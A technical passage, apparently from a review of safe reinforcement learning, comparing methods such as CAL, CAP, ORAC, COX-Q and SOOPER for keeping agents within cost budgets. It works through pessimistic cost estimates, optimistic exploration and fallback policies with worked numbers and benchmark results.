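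CAL uses four cost critics on running tasks and six on navigation tasks. The critics train on the same stored steps, differ only in their starting parameters, and build their Bellman targets from their own predictions. When CAL updates the policy and λ, it adds kσ to the critics' average prediction, with k = 0.5 on all but one task. It leaves kσ out of the Bellman targets, where it would build up from step to step.

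The second ingredient is a quadratic term. Write Q̃ for the average pessimistic estimate. The policy update then maximises

Q_r − λ(Q̃ − d) − (ρ/2)(Q̃ − d)²

where ρ is a positive constant. If Q̃ is below the budget by λ/ρ or more, CAL drops both cost terms and maximises reward alone. Otherwise, differentiating the expression shows how heavily the update weighs one unit of cost. Both cases fit in one formula:

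λ̃ = max{0, λ + ρ(Q̃ − d)}

Suppose the discounted budget is 2.5, λ is 2 and ρ is 10. The weight λ̃ is 3 when the estimate is 2.6, 1 when it is 2.4, and zero when it is 2.3 or below. λ can stay high for a long time after cost has fallen, whereas λ̃ responds immediately. But λ̃ depends on the pessimistic estimate, so the agent can't use it to detect that the estimate is too high.

The quadratic term also steadies training, as a very small example shows. Let a single number x describe the policy, which earns a reward of x at a cost of x. If x follows its gradient and λ rises at a rate equal to the excess y = x − d, then

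y″ + ρy′ + y = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with friction ρ. Without the quadratic term there is no friction, so the cost oscillates around the budget forever. With ρ = 1, each oscillation is about 3 per cent as large as the one before. With ρ = 10 the oscillations disappear, but the cost approaches the budget about ten times more slowly than the spring's natural pace, and with ρ = 100 about a hundred times more slowly.

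Wu and colleagues prove a general version. They define the "energy" of training as the squared speed at which the policy changes plus half the squared speed at which λ changes. If ρ is large enough, this energy always decreases when the policy is near a local optimum that uses its whole budget. The proof treats the cost estimate as a fixed function of the policy, although real critics keep learning. It also applies to poor local optima of this kind, so the quadratic term can hold an agent at an overly cautious policy.

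A steady policy keeps visiting the same states, so its critics get more data there and their predictions converge. The safety margin kσ, which is added to the predicted cost, shrinks, and policies that appeared just over budget now fall within it. The agent moves towards them and the process repeats. If k = 0.5 and σ falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the margin falls from 0.3 to 0.05. Assuming the average prediction is correct, the highest true cost the agent will accept under a discounted budget of 2.5 rises from 2.2 to 2.45. Under an episode budget of 25, this corresponds to a rise from 22 to 24.5.

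This process reduces disagreement among the critics caused by a shortage of data about the current policy or by constant changes to the policy. It can do little about accidents too rare for the critics to learn from, or about noise from large training steps. It also helps only in situations the policy encounters, because steadier trips through the park give the courier robot's critics little data about a tunnel it avoids.

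### Is steadiness better than a larger margin?

Wu and colleagues tested CAL, with k = 0.5, on Hopper and PointButton2 against versions without the quadratic term, using k = 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, and averaged six training runs for each. CAL's reward and cost fluctuated much less, and its training cost settled closer to the budget. It also had fewer violations than the version with k = 2, even though that version added four times the safety margin for the same disagreement.

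One reason may be that a cost that swings needs a large margin. If the cost swings smoothly between 10 and 30, its average is 20, but it exceeds a budget of 25 a third of the time. To prevent this with a margin alone, the agent would have to lower its average to 15. An agent with a steady cost could average 24 without exceeding the budget.

In CAL's runs, the disagreement between cost critics (σ) fell towards zero and the pessimistic estimate approached the true cost. This is evidence that disagreement can fall where data are plentiful. Critics can also agree because they share the same errors, but here their estimates became accurate. The published curves cover only the full method, so the improvement may be due more to the growing supply of data than to the quadratic term. They also compare the estimate with the true cost only for the policy in use, not for policies the agent rejected.

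The quadratic term needs tuning too. With ρ = 0, severe swings hurt both reward and safety. Larger values reduced the swings but slowed the growth of reward. Wu and colleagues used ρ = 10 on most tasks, 100 on Ant, and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. They present CAL's small number of settings as an advantage, but designers may have to tune ρ instead of k.

They also tried ensembles of two to eight critics and found that more critics generally meant lower cost. They expect a larger ensemble to measure uncertainty more reliably, but part of the effect has a simpler explanation. Their formula for σ divides by the number of critics, which makes σ too small in small ensembles. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of s, the formula gives 0.56s on average with two critics, 0.80s with four and 0.90s with eight. Going from two critics to eight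 therefore raises the addition by 60 per cent even if k stays the same.

### Benchmark results

The main comparison covered five navigation and four running tasks. CAL earned more reward than three other off-policy methods from the same amount of data, and Wu and colleagues report that it also stayed within its budget better. On each task, it took 100,000 to 500,000 steps to reach about the same reward as the best on-policy methods, which trained for 5 million. One on-policy method earned more reward on several navigation tasks, but no on-policy method stayed within budget on all nine.

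Wu and colleagues gave WCSAC, one of the off-policy competitors, a stricter constraint than CAL, which complicates the comparison. WCSAC had to limit the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes, while CAL had to limit only the average over all outcomes. WCSAC's lower reward is therefore unsurprising.

CAL also made 20 training updates for each new step on most tasks, more than its competitors. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the other methods up to 20 updates per step on Hopper and PointButton2. This improved those methods' reward but not their constraint satisfaction, so the extra updates do not explain CAL's safety advantage on those two tasks.

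### The advertising experiment

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy sets bids on behalf of advertisers. The aim was to maximise the advertisers' total payments while giving each advertiser a target return on investment. The experiment lasted four weeks and produced 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers. Each policy could change only once a week, so a bad update could do damage for seven days.

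The strongest competitor by payments was CUP, an on-policy method. Payments are in normalised units.

| Week | CAL, payments | CAL, violation rate | CUP, payments | CUP, violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 656 | 30.6% | 433 | 31.9% |
| 2 | 373 | 23.0% | 117 | 22.6% |
| 3 | 209 | 18.2% | 59 | 20.9% |
| 4 | 226 | 17.3% | 96 | 19.5% |

CAL brought in more money than CUP every week and had a lower violation rate in three weeks out of four. The gap in payments is large, and the setting is far closer to real use than a simulated robot task.

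The experiment is weaker evidence about shrinking margins. Payments and violations both fell over the first three weeks, as the policy gave up revenue to meet more of the targets. If the policy had started too cautious and then relaxed, payments would have risen as it used more of its budget. Even in the fourth week, the violation rate was above 17 per cent. Wu and colleagues did not report the critics' disagreement or test CAL without its quadratic term in this experiment, so the result supports only the method as a whole.

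### Later results with rare costs

Two years later, Li and colleagues used CAL as a baseline for their own method and cut its updates from 20 per step to one. They found that when the cost at each step was either 0 or 1, frequent updates quickly made CAL too conservative and limited its reward. Wu and colleagues' running tasks had instead used the robot's speed as the cost, which gives the critics information at every step.

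Li and colleagues don't explain how the extra updates cause caution. The critics may train repeatedly on the same few costly steps and each generalise from them differently, which would raise σ. If so, the repeated training could increase the disagreement between critics that it is supposed to reduce. But rare costs may not fully explain the caution, because Wu and colleagues describe the costs in PointButton2 as sparse too, and CAL did well there with 20 updates per step.

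Even with one update per step, CAL did not always estimate costs well. Li and colleagues describe all the competing methods on five navigation tasks, including CAL, as either too conservative or unstable. They also found that costs were underestimated early in training, which they regard as the main obstacle on tasks with rare costs. Removing the safety margin too early would make this problem worse.

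They also tested CAL in three simulated driving scenarios, with one training run per method and 2,000 test episodes per scenario. The unsafe events in this table are collisions, leaving the road and serious traffic violations. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Scenario | Unsafe events, SAC-Lag | Unsafe events, CAL | Timeouts, SAC-Lag | Timeouts, CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
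| Overtaking | 196 | 193 | 2 | 1 |
| Intersection | 53 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| T-junction | 81 | 36 | 0 | 17 |

CAL more than halved the number of unsafe events in two scenarios. At the T-junction, it timed out in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes, which is a small loss if caution caused the timeouts. The budget was close to zero and every method exceeded it, so none had unused budget to recover.

Li and colleagues kept CAL's quadratic term in their own method, with ρ = 10. This term has stayed in use more than CAL's 20 updates per step.

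### Adjusting the penalty by observed cost

In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ma, Shen and colleagues change the weight of the penalty instead of trying to reduce the uncertainty. In CAP, the agent learns a model of its environment and practises on simulated steps, which saves real experience. But the model contains errors, so a policy that meets the budget in simulation may exceed it in reality. CAP therefore raises the predicted cost of each step to

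c + κu

where u measures the model's uncertainty and κ is an adjustable weight. Ma and colleagues prove that any policy that meets the budget with these raised costs also meets it in the real environment.

The raised cost cannot be below the true cost if κu is at least as large as the model's error at every simulated step. Let V(s) be the true future cost from state s. The error at a step is γ times the average V of the real next state minus the average V of the predicted one. If the real average is 2.3 and the predicted one is 2.0, the error is about 0.3 when γ is close to 1. The bound holds because a policy's true cost equals its simulated cost plus the discounted sum of these errors.

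The agent doesn't know the future cost V and may have to assume its largest possible value. If a step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.99, V could be as high as 100. A model that gets the next state wrong 1 per cent of the time could then underestimate the cost by nearly 1 at every step. A penalty large enough to cover this error adds up to about 99 over a long episode, after discounting, so no policy would appear to meet a discounted budget of 2.5.

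CAP avoids keeping such a penalty throughout training by adjusting it according to real costs. A simple rule of this type is

κ ← max{0, κ + α(observed cost − d)}

where α is the step size. The courier robot of the earlier example can earn 4 in the park at a cost of 4, 9 in the tunnel at a cost of 9, or 11 on the bridge at a cost of 14. Its budget is 10. If u is 1 for every route and κ starts at 3, the robot mixes park and tunnel and incurs an average cost of 7. With α = 0.1, κ falls by 0.3. If the robot adapts fully between updates, each update removes a tenth of the remaining margin, so the margin halves about every seven updates and reward rises from 7.0 towards 9.4. The rule works even if u is a noisy measure of uncertainty, because it responds to cost alone.

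But if only the tunnel has a margin, the robot mixes park and bridge as before and uses its whole budget, so κ stays at 3. κ would have to fall below about 2.1 before the tunnel became attractive again. Neither CAP nor CAL reliably corrects a margin that makes the agent choose a worse policy with the same cost.

Lower penalties also weaken the safety guarantee. The workshop version of *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends that guarantee to every policy the agent adopts during training, but it can hold only while the penalty covers the model's errors. Observed costs come from policies the agent has already tried. If one κ applies everywhere, a run of safe trips through the park also reduces the penalty on an unexplored bridge, and the agent may exceed its budget there before κ rises again.

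Ma and colleagues tested CAP on tasks where the agent receives measurements of its state and on tasks where it sees only images. They report that it learned from substantially less data than earlier safe methods, with fewer violations. Later comparisons don't establish how CAP would rank today. Li and colleagues, for example, left out all model-based methods because they considered them too different. In 2025, Gao and colleagues' MICE again used observed costs to correct a cost estimate.

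### When the agent cannot gather new data

An offline learner has only a fixed set of recordings, which limits how far training can reduce its uncertainty. Suppose the recordings contain 100 ramp crossings, and a robot falls on one crossing in twenty, with a cost of 1 per fall. The estimated cost per crossing has a standard deviation of about 0.022, so a safety margin of two standard deviations raises an estimate of 0.05 to 0.094. Longer training adds no crossings to the data. It can bring the critics' estimates closer together, but they may be no more accurate.

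Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, use two kinds of pessimism at once. They train their cost critic to minimise

E_D[(Q_c(s, a) − target)²] − α E_π[Q_c(s, a)]

where E_D averages over the recordings and E_π over actions drawn from the current policy. The second term rewards high predictions. For a critic stored as a table, with the target held fixed, the result is

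Q_c(s, a) = target + (α/2) π(a|s)/π_D(a|s)

where π_D(a|s) is again the share of recorded visits to s with action a. Unlike Bharadhwaj and colleagues' penalty, this one still adds α/2 to every target when the policy matches the data, even with unlimited recordings. At γ = 0.99, the additions total 50α over a long episode. With α = 0.02, they would use up the whole of an episode budget of 10, which is about 1 after discounting.

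Guo and colleagues also train four cost critics, and add 2σ to the average estimate before comparing it with the budget. Their k of 2 is four times the value Wu and colleagues used on most tasks.

The method relaxes one precaution during training. At first, the agent maximises reward alone only if its estimated cost is below 80 per cent of the budget. Above 120 per cent, it only reduces cost, and between the two limits it combines both aims. Both limits move to 100 per cent as training continues. This schedule requires no new data, but it runs whether or not the cost estimates have improved.

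The comparison covers four running tasks with an episode budget of 10. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the recordings and 1 is the highest. CPQ is an earlier offline method that also raises cost estimates and trains its reward critic only where the estimated cost is safe.

| Task | Return, Guo and colleagues | Share of budget used | Return, CPQ | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
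| Ant | 0.88 | 89% | −1.01 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 | 0% | 0.71 | 1,470% |
| Hopper | 0.68 | 79% | 0.57 | 0% |
| Walker2D | 0.74 | 30% | 0.08 | 96% |

Guo and colleagues attribute CPQ's low returns to its conservative estimates. This explanation fits well only on Hopper, where CPQ earned less reward and left its whole budget unused. On HalfCheetah it exceeded the budget almost fifteenfold. On Walker2D it used nearly the whole budget but earned almost nothing, and on Ant its return was far below the worst recorded episode, which looks more like a failure to learn than excess caution.

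Guo and colleagues' own method stayed within budget on every task but left between 11 and 100 per cent of the budget unused. On HalfCheetah, no other method that stayed within budget earned more, so leaving budget unused may not have reduced the reward. On Walker2D, another method earned a reward of 0.80 while using only 7 per cent of the budget. A margin of the same size for every policy could not have ruled out that policy while allowing one that used more of the budget, so the lost reward must have another cause, such as unequal margins or the requirement that the learned policy resemble the recorded behaviour.

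Requiring the policy to stay close to the recordings also makes it more cautious. Guo and colleagues tried three schedules for loosening this requirement during training, and the one that loosened it in proportion to the square root of training time earned the most reward. But staying close to the recordings does not by itself make a policy safe. A policy that simply imitated them exceeded the budget on all four tasks, by factors of 4 to 19.

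Guo and colleagues prove limits on lost reward and on violations for a simplified version of their method. More training shrinks only one part of each limit. The other part, ε, depends on the recordings. The number of recorded steps needed is proportional to 1/ε and to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, and the second factor is 100 million at γ = 0.99. A designer with fewer recordings has to accept a larger ε and a safety margin that covers it.

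In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) apply pessimistic estimates to selected actions. They score each recorded step by the largest discounted cost in the steps that follow, then train a second network to generate similar and slightly altered examples. A classifier identifies examples that are unsafe or unlike the recordings, and the method raises their cost estimates and lowers their reward estimates. This should leave the estimates for familiar, safe actions mostly unchanged. Tao and colleagues report competitive reward and better safety than earlier offline methods on a standard set of tasks.

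Pessimism about reward makes a mistake harder to undo. Suppose the method wrongly flags an action, raising its cost estimate by 3 and lowering its reward estimate by 2. With λ = 0.4, the action loses 3.2 points in the comparison with other actions, and correcting the cost estimate would recover only 1.2 of them. The score may also be too strict for a task with a budget. If speeding costs 1 per step, a robot that speeds for one step gets the same score as one that speeds for 25 steps in a row, although a budget of 25 allows both.

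The most direct remedy is to collect a small amount of new experience. Guo and colleagues propose letting the agent measure its policy's cost in a simulator, or collect a limited number of episodes to check the policy and update its critics. The more the cost varies between episodes, the more episodes the agent needs. If the standard deviation is 20 per episode, 100 episodes measure the average cost with a standard error of 2. That would be enough to detect a margin of 8, but could easily miss a margin of 2.

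## Exploring for reward under a limit on real cost

A cautious agent collects little data where its cost estimates are too high, so it may never correct them. One remedy is for the agent to use optimistic estimates to choose what to try, while still using pessimistic ones to judge what is safe.

The same critics can produce both optimistic and pessimistic estimates. Suppose the courier robot has a budget of 10, and its critics predict an average cost of 12 for a new route, with a disagreement of 3. A pessimistic estimate of 15 rules the route out as a regular choice. An optimistic estimate of 9 justifies a few trips to find out the true cost. But if the true cost is 15, each trip exceeds the budget by 5, so the agent also needs a limit on the cost it may incur while exploring.

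### Optimism without a spending limit

McCarthy and colleagues added optimistic exploration to Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. Their method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), trains its main policy as WCSAC does but collects data with a second policy.

The second policy uses two optimistic estimates. For reward, ORAC adds a multiple of the critics' disagreement to their average prediction. Each critic also predicts a range of cost levels, from mild to severe. ORAC subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from each level and then averages the most severe ones. It is therefore optimistic where the critics disagree, but still cautious about randomness in outcomes.

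The main policy draws each action from a normal distribution. For exploration, ORAC shifts the mean of this distribution in the direction that most increases

optimistic reward − λ′ × optimistic cost

where λ′ = max{0, λ − (d − optimistic cost)}. The weight on cost falls below λ wherever the optimistic cost is below the limit d. A setting fixes the length of the shift, and this setting shrinks to zero over the course of training.

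ORAC did better than WCSAC in the small maze where WCSAC sometimes took neither path. The short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, the long path always costs 4, and the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes must not exceed 5. When the guard appeared in 15 per cent of episodes, WCSAC learned to take the long path in six of ten training runs and ORAC in all ten. At 10 per cent, WCSAC learned to take it in three runs and ORAC in eight. Both methods judge safety in the same way, so ORAC's advantage came from exploring more. The researchers had helped both methods by placing a small bonus reward in a corner of the maze to encourage agents to explore the long path.

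ORAC's gains were smaller on larger tasks. In CityLearn, a simulation in which the agent keeps a building comfortable through power cuts while drawing little electricity from the grid, average return rose from −1,418 with WCSAC to −1,299 with ORAC. The average cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes rose from 700 to 703, still within the limit of 720, so WCSAC had missed a policy that earned more reward within the limit. On the navigation task PointButton1, with a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes, return rose from 10.1 to 11.2, but both methods exceeded the limit, WCSAC at 11.4 and ORAC at 12.7.

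ORAC doesn't limit cost while it collects data. Suppose the limit is 2.5, the critics' average prediction is 3, and their disagreement is 1. Subtracting the disagreement gives an optimistic cost of 2. If λ is 0.4, λ′ is zero, and the agent explores for reward alone even though the average prediction is over the limit. The length of the shift doesn't depend on cost either. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC aims for a safe final policy and does not guarantee safe exploration.

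However, optimism about cost does not necessarily make the final policy more costly. On PointButton1, McCarthy and colleagues subtracted 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the disagreement, and the final policies had average costs of 7.8, 5.4 and 5.9 respectively. They suggest that the more optimistic agents gathered more useful experience. Two of the three settings had only four training runs, though.

### Choosing a direction that doesn't trade reward for cost

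Li and colleagues apply the budget to data collection as well. Their method, Constrained Optimistic Exploration Q-learning (COX-Q), also shifts the policy's mean, but it sets the direction and length of the shift separately.

Where the predicted cost is within budget, COX-Q moves in the direction that most increases the optimistic reward. (That is the rule in the paper's text. The pseudocode also subtracts λ times the cost direction there.) Where the predicted cost is above budget, COX-Q starts from

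g = g_r − λg_c

where g_r is the direction in which the optimistic reward rises fastest and g_c is the same for the optimistic cost. If moving along g would raise cost or lower reward, the two aims conflict, and COX-Q adjusts g.

Suppose a car can change two things, its acceleration and how far it steers towards an obstacle. One more unit of acceleration adds 2 to reward and 1 to cost, and one more unit of steering adds 1 to cost. Then g_r = (2, 0) and g_c = (1, 1). With λ = 0.5, g is (1.5, −0.5), so the car would accelerate a lot and steer away a little, and its cost would rise by 1. COX-Q removes the part of g that points along g_c:

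g − (g·g_c / g_c·g_c) g_c = (1, −1)

The car now accelerates less and steers away more, so reward rises by 2 and cost stays the same. (The example assumes that the policy is equally random in both parts of the action. The full formula weights each part by its randomness.)

With λ = 3, g is (−1, −3), so the car would brake and steer away, losing 2 units of reward. This time COX-Q removes the component along g_r, leaving (0, −3), so the car steers away without braking. A high multiplier can therefore make ordinary exploration concentrate on slowing down, while COX-Q continues to explore safer behaviour that earns at least as much reward.

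The published formula also covers the case where g both lowers reward and raises cost. This case can never occur, because g is defined as the direction that most increases reward minus λ times cost.

### How far to explore

The length of the shift depends on the critics' average cost prediction, Q̄_c. Let s be the change in Q̄_c per unit of movement in the chosen direction.

- If s is negative, COX-Q uses the full length.
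- If s is positive and Q̄_c is below d, it uses the full length or (d − Q̄_c)/s, whichever is shorter.
- If s is positive and Q̄_c is above d, it does not shift the policy at all.

With d = 2.5, Q̄_c = 2.1 and s = 0.2, the policy can move 2 units before its predicted cost reaches the budget. If the full length is 6, COX-Q therefore stops at 2.

Optimism affects only the direction, since the length depends on the best guess. This is the main difference from ORAC, but it makes the rule vulnerable to errors in the best guess. If the true cost is 3.1 and the critics predict 2.1, the agent still moves 2 units further even though it is already over budget. The rule also counts only future costs, so an agent that has used up its budget early in an episode may explore later as if it had incurred no cost.

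Near an optimum, g is close to zero and its sign keeps changing, so the shift becomes random noise. COX-Q therefore also adjusts the shift's maximum length using the average cost of recently collected steps. The agent explores further if this average is below the budget and less far if it is above. As printed, the formula has the opposite sign and would lengthen the shift when the average is over budget. Conservative and Adaptive Penalty also responds to observed cost, but changes the cost estimate instead of the amount of exploration.

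### Truncated quantile critics

COX-Q trains five critics for cost and five for reward, and each predicts 25 or 32 quantiles of the possible outcomes. COX-Q pools the predictions from all five cost critics, sorts them, drops the lowest few and trains the critics on the rest. For reward, it drops the highest instead. If five predicted costs are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7, dropping one of the zeros raises their average from 2 to 2.5.

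Dropping low predictions raises the cost estimate even when all the critics agree, because costs vary from one outcome to the next. This increase therefore doesn't have to shrink as data accumulate. It also enters the Bellman target, so it can build up from step to step. The advantage of this method is that a designer can control the increase finely by dropping only a few predictions from a pool of 125.

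Pooling gives every critic the same target, which removes one cause of needless disagreement. Li and colleagues still call the reliability of the critics' disagreement their method's main limitation. Critics trained on the same pool may give similar estimates even for unfamiliar actions, and optimism would then give the agent no reason to try them.

Li and colleagues tested the method on running, navigation and driving tasks. They dropped low predictions of cost only in the running tasks. In navigation, dropping too many predictions can slow learning because rewards and costs are rare, so they dropped none and used a pessimistic estimate like WCSAC's to update the policy and λ. In driving, they dropped one reward prediction and no cost predictions.

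### Running and navigation

In the four running tasks, with ten training runs per method, COX-Q's cost during training stayed near or below the budget, which Li and colleagues give as 5 in their main text and 25 in their appendix. Other off-policy methods had higher training costs on at least one task. COX-Q also achieved high returns, and the cost of its final policies soon fell almost to zero.

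They present the low final cost as an advantage and credit it partly to dropping predictions. But the low cost also means that the final policies left almost the whole budget unused. The lost reward is probably small, because a budget of 25 allows speeding on only 2.5 per cent of the steps in a full episode. A robot that ran 50 per cent faster on those steps would cover 1.25 per cent more distance.

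Li and colleagues tested which part of COX-Q mattered by comparing it with two other versions on four tasks. Both kept the quantile critics, but one had no optimistic exploration and the other used ORAC's. All three versions had higher returns than the competing methods, so the critics seem to explain most of the gain in reward. In the running tasks, both kinds of optimistic exploration raised training cost, but COX-Q kept it below the budget.

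In the navigation tasks, the three versions performed about equally well, partly because the reward and cost directions rarely conflicted. They did so in under 10 per cent of cases during the first 200,000 steps, and in under 2 per cent on a box-pushing task. The agent also started over budget, so COX-Q's rule kept exploration short.

When costs are rare, Li and colleagues consider the early underestimation of cost mentioned above a bigger problem than exploration. It led agents to exceed the budget both while collecting data and in tests. Li and colleagues propose replaying informative past steps more often, so that the critics learn more from the few that incurred a cost.

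### Two thousand drives per scenario

In the driving test described above for Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), the episode limit was 0.01 and each unsafe event cost 10, so a car could have one such event in 1,000 episodes. The agents exceeded this limit throughout training. Li and colleagues switched off the adjustment based on recent cost because it would have reduced exploration to nothing. The test therefore mainly tests how COX-Q chooses its exploration direction.

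For a fair comparison, they gave ORAC the same quantile critics as COX-Q. The table also includes CAL, which has no optimistic exploration.

| Scenario | Result | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Overtaking | Test timeouts | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Overtaking | Unsafe events in training | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Test collisions | 23 | 18 | 12 |
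| Intersection | Test timeouts | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Intersection | Unsafe events in training | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test collisions | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| T-junction | Test timeouts | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| T-junction | Unsafe events in training | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

When overtaking, ORAC's car failed to reach its goal in time in 44 per cent of episodes, while COX-Q's car never timed out. The two cars collided about equally often, so ORAC's hesitation did not visibly improve safety. Among episodes without a timeout, ORAC's car collided or left the road in 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for COX-Q's.

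The explanation is probably the same as in the car example. While predicted cost stays above the limit, λ keeps rising, and an agent that only weighs reward against cost explores more and more by slowing down. COX-Q's agent is not allowed to give up reward this way, so it collects more data on reaching the goal safely. Both methods used the same type of critics, so a difference in how they estimate cost is unlikely to be the original cause of the timeouts.

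COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC, but always more than CAL. Optimistic exploration still exposed the car to some extra danger, but it led to fewer collisions later.

All these figures come from one training run per method and scenario, with the same random seed. Two thousand test episodes measure one trained policy well, but they don't show how much the result would change if the method were trained again. Chance in the test episodes alone could explain the small differences in collisions between ORAC and COX-Q. The gap of 887 timeouts is too large for that, but it could still come from one unlucky training run.

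### A cautious policy to fall back on

COX-Q can guard against cost estimates that are too low by dropping the lowest predictions and by exploring less when recent costs exceed the budget. Neither method guarantees that the agent stays within budget early in training, when its critics are least accurate. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a second policy, already known to be safe, to fall back on. This fallback policy may earn little reward, but it must stay within budget. It can come from a simulator or from recorded data.

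Bura and colleagues combined optimism and pessimism in a similar way in 2022. Their method, DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), guarantees safety and an eventually optimal policy, but only for problems with few enough states and actions to list in a table. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, extends the idea to continuous states and actions, such as a robot's position and steering.

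SOOPER learns a model that predicts the next state, together with its uncertainty σ. Before each action, it adds up

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the action and then following the fallback

If the total is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the courier robot has incurred a cost of 3 out of a budget of 10, and discounting is negligible. The estimated cost of stepping onto the bridge and then returning by the fallback route is 5, and the method adds 1.5 for uncertainty. The total is 9.5, so the robot goes ahead. If the method added 2.5 instead, the total would be 10.5, and the robot would turn back.

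The filter of Bharadhwaj and colleagues evaluates an action by the risk of continuing with the current policy. SOOPER checks only whether the agent can still retreat without exceeding its cost budget, so it can allow the first steps of a route before establishing that the whole route is safe. Unlike COX-Q, it also tracks the total cost so far in the current episode.

### The safety theorem

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER's expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. The proof needs several assumptions:

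- Random disturbances to the next state follow a normal distribution and are independent from step to step.
- Small changes in state or action cause only limited changes in the next state, the reward and the cost, and the designer knows these limits.
- The environment's behaviour belongs to a known class of smooth functions, so data from one place say something about nearby places.
- The model is calibrated, meaning that the true behaviour always lies within its stated range of uncertainty.
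- The fallback meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

The fallback's pessimistic cost includes a penalty at every step equal to σ multiplied by

C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n)β/ω

where C is a bound on the size of the quantities involved, n is the number of measurements that describe a state, β sets the width of the uncertainty range and ω is the standard deviation of the disturbances. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 1 and ω = 0.1, the multiplier is 2,970. Even if σ were only 0.0001 at every step, the penalties would add about 30 to the cost of a long episode, against a discounted budget of perhaps 2.5. The theorem shows that enough pessimism makes exploration safe, but the amount it requires could keep the agent on its fallback for a very long time. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat the multiplier as an adjustable setting.

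### How the permitted set grows

At first, the agent can use only policies that stay within the cost limit under the worst plausible model, and the best policy may not be among them. As the agent collects data, the range of plausible models narrows, the pessimistic cost estimate falls towards the true cost, and the agent can use more policies.

An agent that pursues only reward may not collect the data it needs. Earlier methods, including DOPE, therefore began with a phase in which the agent ignored reward and explored only to enlarge the permitted set. SOOPER combines exploration with the pursuit of reward by adding a bonus proportional to σ to the reward. The bonus encourages the agent to visit uncertain places even where it expects little reward, which counters the loop in which an avoided route yields no data and so stays forbidden.

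The agent trains in its learned model, where the problem with a cost limit becomes an ordinary reward problem without a Lagrange multiplier. A simulated episode ends as soon as the agent would have to switch to the fallback, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would still earn. If the fallback would earn 20 from there and the agent could safely earn 35 by another route, the agent learns to take that route.

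Wendl and colleagues also limit the reward lost during learning. Regret is the difference between the best feasible policy's reward and the agent's reward, added up over N episodes. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

Γ^(7/2) √N

where Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about its environment in that time. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the average loss per episode. But Γ grows with N, and the average loss is certain to vanish only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). Very smooth environments satisfy this condition, but rougher ones may not.

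The bound on the probability of an unnecessary switch also depends on how much budget would remain if the agent followed the best policy up to some point and then switched to the fallback. It is proportional to the model's uncertainty divided by the smallest such remainder. If that remainder is halved, the uncertainty must also be halved to give the same bound. Excess caution may therefore last longest when the best policy uses nearly its whole budget.

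The proof requires this remainder to be positive at every point in every episode, which is stricter than staying within budget on average. The courier robot's best mixture of routes earned an average of 9.4 by taking the bridge, at a cost of 14, in one episode out of five. SOOPER would stop the robot on the bridge because that episode's cost would exceed 10. Even with a perfect model, the robot could then earn at most 9, by always taking the tunnel.

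SOOPER converges to the best feasible policy only if the fallback's future cost is no higher than that policy's from any state. Otherwise, as Wendl and colleagues note, it finds only the best policy that still lets the agent switch to the fallback and stay within budget.

### Simulations and a real race car

In practice, SOOPER uses an ensemble of neural networks as its model and their disagreement as σ. Wendl and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks in which the fallback came from a simulator with slightly different physics. They trained each method five times from the same starting policy. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on every task, and its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so.

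One experiment varied the multiplier on σ in a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted range. A larger multiplier, meaning more pessimism, made the agent meet the budget more consistently but earn slightly less reward. This was a single task, so the result doesn't show that pessimism gives up little reward in general.

Another test on the navigation task PointGoal2 started agents from three fallback policies with different levels of caution. The agents reached near-optimal reward from all three and stayed within budget, so starting with a very cautious policy didn't permanently limit the reward they could reach.

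SOOPER also used its fallback less often as training went on. To see why, Wendl and colleagues removed the rule that ends simulated episodes when the agent switches to the fallback. Costs then stayed high on the pole-swinging and racing tasks, because the agent received no signal that its plans would trigger the fallback. The permitted set stayed too narrow when the exploration bonus was too small, while too large a bonus made the agent spend time exploring that it could have spent earning reward.

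A fallback that is merely safe can slow learning. In a navigation task with a smaller goal than before, a hand-written braking policy kept the robot within budget, but the agent learned more slowly than with a fallback that could already navigate. Agents that started with only a fallback did not learn the task within 200 episodes.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Touching a tyre incurred a cost that increased with the car's kinetic energy. On average over five runs, SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator and roughly doubled the reward while staying within budget throughout training. It also improved on a fallback policy trained from about ten minutes of recorded driving, again without exceeding the budget.

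The race car test is stronger evidence than a simulated one because delays in the car's controls and sensors violate the theorem's assumptions. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues also added random errors of up to a quarter of the maximum action, and SOOPER stayed within budget. But both tests began with a fallback that was cautious enough for the real conditions, so they don't show what would happen with one that wasn't.

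### Accurate critics, a safe fallback or a calibrated model

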